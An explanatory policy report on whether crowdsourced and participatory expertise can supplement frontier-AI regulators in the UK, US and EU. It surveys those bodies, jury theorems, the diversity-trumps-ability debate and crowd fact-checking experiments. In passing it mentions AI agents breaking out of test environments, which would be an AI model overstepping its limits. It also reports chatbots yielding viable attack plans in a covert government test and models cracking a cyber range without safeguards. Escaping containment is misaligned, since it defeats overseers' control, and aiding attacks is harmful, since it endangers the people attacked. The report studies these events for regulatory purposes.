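# Can crowdsourced and participatory expertise supplement specialist regulators of frontier AI?

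## Who regulates frontier AI, and what outsiders might add

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose risks nobody yet understands well. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023 several governments have set up specialist regulators, which are public bodies with their own technical staff and a legal or official mandate to test AI models, set rules for them or enforce those rules. People who work for neither a regulator nor a developer also have much of the relevant knowledge. They include independent researchers, everyday users, people whose jobs or safety the systems affect, and citizens who have a stake in how much risk their country runs. People disagree about whether this distributed expertise can help a specialist regulator, or even make one unnecessary.

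Frontier AI is hard to regulate in large part because it advances quickly. On 1 December 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest cyberattack test it had yet designed. The test simulates the computer network of a fictional research company. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, but it was solved the first time the institute used it. One of the models, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours and had no human help. The simulated network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result does not show what a customer could do to a defended company. The institute nevertheless regards the result as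 a lower bound on what the models can do.

To keep up, regulators need people who know how such models behave, and most of those people work for the developers. Moritz von Knebel makes this point in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec, arguing that a regulator has to understand capabilities that change fast, anticipate harms that have not yet happened, and write standards for systems that may not exist yet. According to the brief, companies produce the evidence for this work in private, protect it with intellectual property rights, and outspend any regulator on research, and a regulator that falls far enough behind no longer knows which questions to ask.

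Developers' own knowledge is incomplete too. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that AI companies sometimes don't know what their agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) are doing. She added that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). So regulators may need some information that neither they nor the firms they regulate have.

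### Six regulatory tasks

Regulation is a bundle of different jobs, and outsiders may suit some of them much better than others.

1. Finding hazards means noticing a danger in the first place: in spring 2026 staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog that works for Congress, covertly tried four commercial chatbots and got usable help with planning attacks from all of them, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports.
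2. Measuring hazards means putting a size on a known danger, as UK AISI does when it sets a model loose on a simulated network and records how far it gets.
3. Deciding acceptable risk means settling, for instance, whether a company may sell a model that can break into such a network, to whom, and behind what safeguards.
4. Drafting rules means turning decisions of that kind into a text, as nearly 1,000 participants helped to do for the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document by which providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
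5. Checking compliance means finding out whether developers do what the rules require, for example by asking them which outside experts tested a model and how they monitor it after release.
6. Enforcing means acting against a developer who breaks the rules, with a fine or an order to take a model off the market.

GAO and UK AISI have both tested AI models, but their tests required very different resources. GAO's staff used products on general sale without the developers' knowledge, and many people outside government could have done the same. But GAO could not tell by itself whether the chatbots' plans would work, so it asked experts, who confirmed that they would. UK AISI needs companies to grant it access before launch, and it needs engineers who can build a realistic network and keep it secure. Neither kind of skill helps much in deciding how much risk to accept, since a test can show a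 minister how often a model breaks in but not what rate is tolerable. Enforcement depends on the legal power to compel a company, which volunteers lack regardless of their number.

### Crowdsourcing, participation and the open-source method

Crowdsourcing is an open call for anyone to contribute information, tests, forecasts or solutions. Whoever issued the call keeps the decision and may ignore the answers. Participation goes further by giving affected people or citizens a part in deciding. Its best-known form is the citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror a population, which hears experts, deliberates and makes recommendations. How much its members share in the decision depends on what the government has promised to do with those recommendations. The open-source method, which takes its name from software, means publishing a tool, a test or the text of a rule so that anyone can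 inspect it and propose changes. Because outsiders can examine the thing itself instead of only answering a request for information, they may find faults that nobody had thought to ask about.

One exercise can combine these. An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes a complaint tool for individuals and organisations, and draft guidelines on which anyone may comment until 8 January 2027. The complaint tool gathers information from a crowd, and the draft guidelines are both an open text and an open call. Neither is participation in the sense above, because the European Commission alone decides what the final guidelines say, but officials in many countries use the word for such exercises.

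Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's testing centre in its earlier form, argues for applying the open-source method to measuring hazards. His *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) describes a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what anybody can check, and calls for public, standardised testing tools with formal reasoning checks built in. Taylor runs Axiomatic AI, so he has a stake in how the field develops. Safety also limits how open testing can be. GAO withheld its prompts and the chatbots' detailed answers for safety reasons, and some tests of dangerous capabilities would serve as instructions if published in full.

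Outside input supplements a regulator if the regulator still decides and enforces, and replaces one if no such body does, so the same activity can do either. Under the AI Act, Virkkunen said, providers of very capable models must have external experts test them, and European officials can then demand the results and act on them. These testers supplement a regulator. In the United States, six companies have agreed to hire external auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House, and their boards are to review compliance. If no public body can act on what the auditors find, the auditors come close to replacing a regulator.

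### The specialist bodies in late 2026

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. It began under the Biden administration, when leading developers agreed to share details of their models with a new federal testing unit. Participation was voluntary and still is. Until recently the unit was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress and the department give it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November. It has no permanent director. The government hired one in April and dismissed him within days; his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director.

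CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments of models. In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to halt publication while the government implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes the instruction to a dispute inside the administration, in which Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary wanted model testing to give more weight to security. The centre continued testing internally, but the halt was a considerable loss for outsiders, because other researchers can check and build on a civilian agency's published findings. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the halt was continuing.

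The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays the official explanation that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they agree in substance. Critics fear that politicians will alter or bury inconvenient findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and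 perhaps more money, a reasonable hope given its budget of $10 million a year.

Part of the American system is now secret. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, provides for a classified benchmark of AI models' capabilities in cyber operations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, explains the process. National security officials build the benchmark, and a model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". If the developer takes part in the scheme, the government then asks for up to 30 days' access to the model before it goes to a first group of "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

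Liu objects that nobody outside this small group can catch a mistake. As a remedy, Liu proposes a narrow kind of outside expertise, drawn from federally funded research centres whose staff already work in secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. These centres would assess the models, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final say. Liu concedes that this would add some delay. It would also give the general public no larger role than it has now.

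There is also a broader framework for the voluntary testing of frontier models. The White House finalised the text in August 2026 but had still not released it on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on the delay. Outsiders have therefore had little chance to judge the framework or find gaps in it.

The administration has publicly promoted self-policing. On 3 December 2026 its officials met the signatories of the White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed on dates for carrying it out. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the same January date the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review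 compliance. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' self-policing. Outsiders can hold the companies to the dates set in December, but those dates do not provide for an inspector.

Britain has taken testing more seriously. UK AISI was set up in 2023 and gets access to many frontier models before launch. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year if the Associated Press's ratio is right. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the government announced a further £120 million in October 2026 for testing, research and technical standards. That is about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is sixteen times CAISSI's yearly allocation, although the two are not directly comparable because the Treasury gives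 its figure as a total.

UK AISI does not license models, however, and cannot keep them off the market. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute will also publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. These measures increase the institute's influence but do not give it the power to compel companies.

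In the European Union, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover for breaches of the December ban on intimate imagery, which the AI Office enforces with national authorities. In September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the EU could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*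 (Cornelißen, 2026).

The AI Office has started by asking companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture.

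A scientific panel advises the AI Office, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* attributes the requests about safety, external evaluation and monitoring to the panel's advice. The article calls these requests an investigation, but Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that requests for information come first and a formal investigation could follow.

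Some lawyers hold that the AI Act covers only models on the market, which would exclude models still in testing, where most of the recent trouble arose. A Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during testing but begins to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court takes the narrower view, the strongest of the three regulators will have no authority over the stage of development when an outside warning would be most useful.

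Britain's institute can test models but cannot forbid them. The AI Office has that power, but it depends on the companies' answers for much of its information. CAISSI is closest to the developers, has the least money and publishes nothing.

### Hiring, dependence and capture

More money would help these bodies recruit the right people, but it would not be enough on its own. Von Knebel names higher pay in the private sector as the main obstacle to recruitment. The brief gives no salary or vacancy figures for AI regulators. It cites a survey in which most public-sector professionals saw a lack of skills as a barrier to implementing AI, but that result concerns the use of AI in government more than the regulation of AI. Regulators almost certainly have trouble recruiting, but it is unclear how much.

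Besides pay, rules meant to slow the revolving door between regulator and industry can also deter recruits. A government can impose a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not take jobs in the industry, but this makes the public post less attractive to the people it needs. The evidence on the revolving door is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which firms preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, and others in which commissioners who later joined industry grew friendlier to it in their final year. People with first-hand knowledge of frontier models have usually gained it at a frontier developer, which can count against them in Washington. The CAISI director who lasted only days in April was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials told the Hindustan Times's sources that they attributed his removal to the administration's quarrel with that company.

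A regulator that cannot hire people with the knowledge it needs has to get that knowledge elsewhere, and the nearest source is the industry. Regulatory capture can begin this way, with a regulator, or a body acting for it, coming to serve the firms it oversees. Von Knebel distinguishes three routes to capture. The first is through money and jobs, and the second is cultural, when officials come to see the industry's people as colleagues or defer to their standing. The third, informational capture, matters most in a technical field. A company can overwhelm officials with detail or show them only the evidence that suits it, and officials who cannot check will rely on the company's facts even without bribes or bad faith. Carpenter and Moss (2013) distinguish weak capture, where regulation does less good than it could, from strong capture, where it is worse than no regulation.

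The current arrangements show signs of dependence on industry, though these do not by themselves establish capture. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a public body with a safety mission, with up to £200 million in credits to use their models. OpenAI has lobbied for more money and support for CAISSI. The trade association techUK asked for more funding for UK AISI before the Budget, and its *Budget Bytes* counts the £120 million as a win. Developers may support these bodies because a company with a sound product gains from a competent and credible tester. They may also prefer a voluntary testing body to security agencies that might delay a release. The public record does not show which motive weighs more.

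Outside experts give officials a second source of knowledge against which to check a company's claims, which makes informational capture harder. But industry can influence outsiders too. Von Knebel cites the EU's expert group on AI ethics, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight", and the group dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Companies also have an advantage in open consultations, because detailed technical submissions cost money to write and companies have the most to spend. Regulators also lose outside expertise when the people who provide it leave. Von Knebel therefore wants regulators to build their own staff while they draw on others, and warns that outside help can deepen their dependence if they don't learn from it.

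### Three positions

Some people think specialists should lead, because only a permanent body of trained and politically neutral staff can judge technical evidence and be held accountable for the result. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, for example, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others think the public should decide, because how much danger people must live with is a question of values, and an engineer's opinion on that counts no more than anyone else's. A third group wants private or distributed bodies to do most of the regulating, because auditors, companies and open communities of testers have skills and speed that a government office cannot match. The White House accord is the closest thing to a trial of this third view.

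Few people need to take the same one of these positions on all six tasks. Someone who wants trained staff to measure what a model can do may still want citizens to decide how much risk is acceptable, and may accept a private auditor checking the paperwork. Disagreement is strongest over acceptable risk, where specialists have the weakest claim to decide, and over compliance, where a private auditor is paid by the company it inspects.

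## Theory: when many people judge better than a few specialists

The three positions depend partly on whether a large, mixed group judges better than a small, trained one. Mathematicians and social scientists have worked out conditions under which the large group does. Most of their results apply only to questions with a right answer, and only some regulatory questions have one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

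The oldest result comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose that *n* people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that the majority decides. Each person votes correctly with the same probability *p*. Their votes are also independent, so that one person's being right or wrong gives no clue to whether the next person is. If *n* is odd, which rules out ties, the probability of a correct majority is

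$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula adds the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. If *p* is above one half, the total rises towards 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the total falls towards 0, and a single voter does better than any larger group.

A large group's majority vote can be very accurate even if each member is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 57% of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 84%, and with 1,001 it is above 99.9%. But if each of the 101 is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

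Real groups mix people of different competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a very large group is still almost certain to be right if its members are competent on average, but adding members can make a group worse. If a specialist who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 79% of the time, because the two newcomers sometimes outvote the specialist when the specialist is right. It would take about forty independent people of the newcomers' competence to match the specialist. A regulator would therefore lose accuracy by giving a few laypeople equal votes on a technical panel, although it might still gain from what they know.

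### Shared error

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who vote on the same question usually share evidence, concepts and methods. If a thousand outsiders judge a model only by the safety document its developer published, an error in that document can mislead all of them.

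Suppose the shared evidence is good with probability 0.8, in which case each person is right 60% of the time, and misleading with probability 0.2, in which case each is right 30% of the time. The average person is then right 54% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3), above the 50% that Condorcet's theorem requires. But in a large crowd, about 60% of votes are correct when the evidence is good and about 30% when it is misleading, so the majority is almost always right with good evidence and almost always wrong with misleading evidence. A crowd of 101 is right about 78% of the time, and no crowd of any size gets above 80%, the probability that the evidence is good. A single specialist who is right 90% of the time is therefore more accurate than any such crowd.

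Even if the specialist in this example never erred on good evidence, they would have to be right in half of the misleading cases to reach 90%. That requires evidence the crowd lacks or a better way of reading the evidence. UK AISI can get such additional evidence through its access to models before launch. A regulator that works only from the companies' own documents may make the same error as the crowd.

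A crowd in this position benefits from more sources, not more people. Suppose that five large groups each have their own source, and that each source independently has a 0.8 probability of being good. If a regulator takes each group's majority verdict and follows the majority of those five verdicts, it is right about 94% of the time and beats the specialist. If it pools all the individual votes instead, it is right only about 74% of the time. In this example, misleading evidence pulls people further from an even split than good evidence does, so the pooled vote is right only if at least four of the five sources are good. An official who counts comments for and against a proposal makes the same mistake, and would do better to ask how many separate bodies of evidence the comments rely on.

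Discussion gives each person more sources to draw on, which should improve individual judgment, but it also makes everyone's sources more alike, which can lead people to make the same errors. A citizens' assembly starts with varied members and then has them all hear the same experts. If those experts are wrong in the same direction, adding members to the assembly won't correct the error.

### Does diversity trump ability?

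Condorcet's voters choose between given answers, whereas Lu Hong and Scott Page considered people who search for an answer. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they claimed that a team drawn at random from a varied pool of capable problem solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals.

In their model there is a finite set of possible solutions, *X*, and a function *V* that gives each solution a value. Exactly one solution, *x\**, has the highest value. A problem solver is a function *φ* that starts from any solution and either moves to another or stays put. The theorem needs several assumptions:

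- All solvers value solutions in the same way, and no two solutions have the same value.
- No solver ever makes things worse, so *V*(*φ*(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*), and a second attempt by the same solver adds nothing, so *φ*(*φ*(*x*)) = *φ*(*x*).
- Every solver fails to reach *x\** from at least one starting point.
- From every solution short of *x\**, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement.
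- One solver has a better average result than all the others.
- A group works as a relay: each member starts where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.
- There is an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver.

If these conditions hold, then with probability one there are numbers *N* and *N*₁, with *N* ≥ *N*₁, such that *N*₁ randomly drawn solvers together outperform the best *N*₁ solvers from a random draw of *N*.

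Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example of solvers taking turns to improve a solution. Four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The best solver can move from a to b and from c to d, but gets stuck at b when starting from a alone. A weaker colleague can only move from b to c. Together they can go from a to b, then to c, then to d.

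In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She imagined picking solvers from a pool of six by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly pick the best solver at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver. By assumption fifty copies do no better than one, and one sometimes fails. So the theorem compares the whole pool with a single member of it, and has no bearing on whether to hire twenty varied applicants or the twenty with the highest scores. People also differ from copies of an algorithm because they can divide up work, as ten people painting a house would.

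Thompson also found that the theorem was false as first stated, because it lacked the condition that no two solutions have the same value. She reran the computer simulation that accompanied it, in which each solver searched 2,000 points using three step lengths between 1 and 20. Ten randomly chosen solvers did beat the ten best, but groups whose members differed as much as possible did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that the advantage came from randomness, which often improves search algorithms, and had nothing to do with diversity.

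Defenders have answered both points. Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) argues that Thompson's criticisms are wrong, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, though Kuehn sees value in her remarks on randomisation. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* argues that diversity does explain the simulation and that researchers need a clearer way to measure it. However, Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

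Thompson is right that nobody can cite the theorem as proof that a random panel will outperform experts, and this is the point that matters most for policy. The relay is still a useful idea. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases but defends what he calls "baton-passing", in which one person carries on from where another got stuck. Whether that happens depends on the problem. *Groups of diverse problem solvers* assumes that someone in the pool can always improve on a poor solution, but in a real technical field everyone outside the specialist group may get stuck sooner than the specialists.

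Other research suggests which problems suit diverse or large groups and which suit specialists. The introduction to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that diversity has mattered more than ability when groups estimate a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may be the worse choice for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

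### Landemore's argument for democratic decisions

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who in 2026 proposed a citizens' assembly on AI, has built the best-known case for democracy on this theorem. *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (Landemore, 2012) assumes that much of politics is problem solving among people who share a goal. Her example is a neighbourhood in New Haven, Connecticut, where muggers kept attacking people on a bridge. A parked police car helped only while it was there. Somebody suggested lights, but a city technician explained that high-voltage equipment under the bridge made electric lighting complicated. Another participant suggested solar lamps, and when the city's accountant said there was no money, someone else proposed using federal stimulus funds. The city installed three lamps for $40,000, and by November 2010 nobody had reported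 another mugging there.

Landemore reads this as a group of non-experts doing better than the police. But the group relied heavily on the technician and the accountant, who ruled out ideas that would have failed. The residents supplemented the officials, who still had to approve and install the lamps. Everybody involved also wanted fewer muggings. Landemore deliberately sets aside conflicts over values, which she says would have made the problem harder to solve. Barrett thinks baton-passing can also work when people with different values bargain. The argument would then apply more widely, but a bargain that satisfies the parties might not be the safest option.

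Her next premise is that differences in how people think matter more to a group's success than its members' ability. She bases this on the theorem, so her argument depends on the theorem's assumptions. She also assumes that anyone can judge a proposed solution accurately and easily. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, objects that this approach underestimates the complexity of political problems. The assumption about judging solutions is easy to miss in the New Haven case because residents could see within months whether the muggings had stopped, but nobody can tell that quickly whether a safeguard against a rare AI catastrophe has worked.

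Landemore infers from this that larger groups are usually smarter, because more people bring more ways of thinking. Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends giving more political power to the knowledgeable, agreed on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) that democracy is better than oligarchy, but asked whether rule by everyone beats rule by "the many but not quite all". A group that leaves out its least informed members may keep nearly all of its useful variety, and Landemore's inference gives no reason to expect the last people admitted to add more insight than error.

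A parliament cannot seat everyone, and Landemore argues that the safest way to choose its members is by lot, which reproduces the variety of the whole population. Her reason is that political problems are unpredictable, so nobody can tell in advance whose way of thinking a future problem will require. This is a good argument for a general legislature but a weaker one for a body with a single subject. Landemore acknowledges that if we knew which problems were coming, we would pick more people with relevant and unusual views. An AI regulator knows some of its problems in advance, such as AI models helping people carry out cyberattacks, and can look for people who understand them.

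Her argument also requires the average citizen to be reasonably competent, which is the premise Brennan attacks hardest. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes, Brennan argues that systematic error among citizens would undermine all three purely theoretical cases for democracy, which rest on Condorcet's theorem, Hong and Page's theorem, and the hope that random errors cancel out. Each case fails because everyone gets stuck at the same wrong answer, as the crowd with misleading evidence did. An essay hosted by the University of Pennsylvania describes one way this can happen, in which typical voters choose a party because people like them support it and then adopt its positions.

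Experts can be systematically wrong too. Crooked Timber's *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023) replies to Brennan that experts, including its own authors, can be at least as eager as ordinary citizens to seize on ideas that suit their ideology. A review of Brennan's *Against Democracy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that his theory of individual voters is too weak to support his conclusions about how well democracies work. Deciding who counts as competent is also difficult. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people judge better than others, but argues that those excluded from decisions could rightly object, because nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt.

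Landemore concludes in *Democratic Reason* that a democratic procedure is likely to decide better than any undemocratic one, such as "a council of experts" (quoted in Ancell 2016, *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*). The theorem cannot support so general a claim. Brennan's reply does not establish the opposite either, since widespread ignorance among voters does not show that any particular set of experts is free of shared error. Kling suggests that the issue comes down to which side is more overconfident, which only evidence can settle.

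### Dispersed knowledge and kinds of expertise

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argued against central economic planning, gave a different reason to look beyond specialists. Much useful knowledge, he wrote, consists of facts about a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. The people who have these facts can use them, but a planner cannot collect them all, and official statistics leave out the details that make them useful. But Hayek allowed that a well-chosen body of experts might be best placed when the knowledge is scientific, though someone would still have to choose the experts.

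Some knowledge about AI fits Hayek's description well. A pharmacist may notice that a chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names, a pair no central tester would think to try. But Hayek wanted the people on the spot to make the decisions themselves, with prices to coordinate them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users save tin without needing to know why. AI hazards have no comparable price. The pharmacist earns nothing by reporting the fault, and the developer may not bear the cost of the harm. A regulator that wants this knowledge has to set up a channel for it, and should let people describe what happened in their own words to preserve the details.

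A person can have local knowledge without being able to judge a technical question. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in work they began publishing in 2002, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to advance a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with its practitioners without being able to do what they do. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists. In a blind test, physicists could not reliably tell his answers to questions about their field from those of another physicist.

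Contributory expertise does not require a qualification. After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached the hills of Cumbria in 1986, government scientists gave sheep farmers advice that took too little account of how the farmers grazed their animals. The farmers had no scientific training, but they knew things the scientists needed to know. In AI, a hobbyist who repeatedly finds ways around a model's safeguards has contributory expertise in testing. A policy analyst who can follow a conversation between engineers, but has never built a test, has interactional expertise. The analyst can question a company well and help write a rule that engineers will understand, but a regulator needs people who have run tests to tell whether someone has run one badly.

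Collins and Evans also argue that expertise entitles a person to a say only in the technical part of a decision, and that the political part belongs to citizens in general.

### The conditions applied to the six tasks

Based on these theories, three questions matter for each regulatory task: whether many people hold separate pieces of the evidence, whether others can easily check a proposed answer, and how much the answer depends on values.

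| Task | Dispersed evidence? | Checkable answer? | Dependent on values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | Yes, among users and researchers | Often, by repeating the failure | Slightly |
| Measuring hazards | Partly; some needs access before launch | Partly | Slightly |
| Deciding acceptable risk | Yes, about how people would be affected | No | Heavily |
| Drafting rules | Yes, about how rules work in practice | Only after years of use | Partly |
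| Checking compliance | No, mostly inside the company | Yes, with access to records | Slightly |
| Enforcing | No, mostly in the case file | Yes, in court | Partly |

Crowds are best suited to finding hazards, because one correct report is enough and no majority is needed. If each of 300 people has an independent 1% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). An average competence of 1% would be far too low for a majority vote to work. However, somebody has to check the reports. If one person in ten also sends in a false alarm, the regulator receives about 30 false alarms for every three correct reports. Most faults can be checked by repeating the prompt, but checking the most dangerous ones takes specialists, as in GAO's test of the four chatbots.

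Testers can build on each other's work when measuring a model's hazards. A successful break-in is easy to verify, but a failed attempt proves much less because a better prompt or tool might have succeeded. An outside tester can therefore continue where UK AISI stopped and show that a model is more capable than the institute thought. Measurement also requires contributory expertise, and often requires access that the public lacks. Testers who all rely on the same benchmark share its faults, so adding a second method is more useful than repeating the first many times.

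Deciding how much risk is acceptable involves a question of fact and a question of value. The factual question is how likely a model is to cause a disaster. It has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it, and forecasting experiments have tested crowds on questions of this kind. The value question is how much risk a country should accept in return for the benefits, and it may have no correct answer independent of what its people want. If there are moral facts, as some philosophers believe, a jury theorem could in principle apply to this question too, but there would be no agreed way to check the result. The better reason for including citizens is that they have to live with the risk and so have a right to a say in it.

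Rule drafting can also work as a relay, since each commenter can fix a fault that earlier readers missed, but it fails two of the model's conditions. Companies and their critics want different things from the text, so they disagree about which changes are improvements. Also, when a clause is drafted, nobody can show that it will work, and *The more the merrier?* found large groups at a disadvantage in that situation. Open comment can reveal errors and unforeseen cases, but someone still has to decide which changes to accept.

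Outsiders add least to checking compliance, because most of the evidence is in the company's records and on its computers. If they can read only what the company publishes, they all rely on the same source, however many they are. Employees are the main exception, and a single employee with first-hand knowledge may be more useful than thousands of readers. Incidents that affect people outside the company are another exception, because they can provide evidence against what the company has told the regulator.

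The question of whether a company broke a rule has a right answer, and verdicts on such questions are the standard case for Condorcet's theorem. But jurors judge evidence that someone with legal powers has gathered, so adding jurors cannot make up for missing evidence.

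## Experiments: crowds and specialists given the same task

Nobody can tell from theory alone how competent real crowds are, or how often their members make the same mistake, so researchers have put the same questions to laypeople, specialists and, more recently, AI systems. In most of these experiments, the answers can be scored and participants work from public information. Regulating frontier AI often involves questions without scorable answers and information that isn't public, so each result applies to only some regulatory tasks.

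### Laypeople and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared panels of laypeople with professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. The articles came from Facebook, whose software had favoured those that were spreading widely, dealt with civic or health topics, or looked likely to be false. Three fact-checkers researched each article online for up to half an hour. The 1,128 laypeople, all Americans who do small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site, did no research. Each read only the headline and opening lines of 20 articles and rated their accuracy, taking about 36 seconds per article. Half also saw each article's publisher. The researchers then combined the ratings into panels of various sizes, balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

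The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only about half the time, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A panel of eight laypeople who knew the publisher did almost as well, correlating at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating. A panel of 22 reached 0.66, and performance levelled off at about 26 people. When a panel of 26 rated one article that most fact-checkers had judged true and one that they had not, it rated the true one higher 86% of the time. Ten raters were enough for good results and cost about 90 cents per article.

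This comparison makes the panels look slightly better than they are. It compares the panels' agreement with the average of three fact-checkers to the agreement between two individual fact-checkers, and an average is easier to agree with because individual quirks partly cancel out. If fact-checkers correlate at 0.62 with each other, a fourth of the same quality would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the first three. So 22 laypeople, each reading for half a minute, nearly match one additional professional, which is still impressive.

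The panels did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. Weak raters did little harm. When Allen and colleagues kept only people with above-average political knowledge, a panel of 26 did not do significantly better, although these more knowledgeable panels needed only about half as many people to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports that later experiments have also found that fairly small groups of non-experts can match experts at this task.

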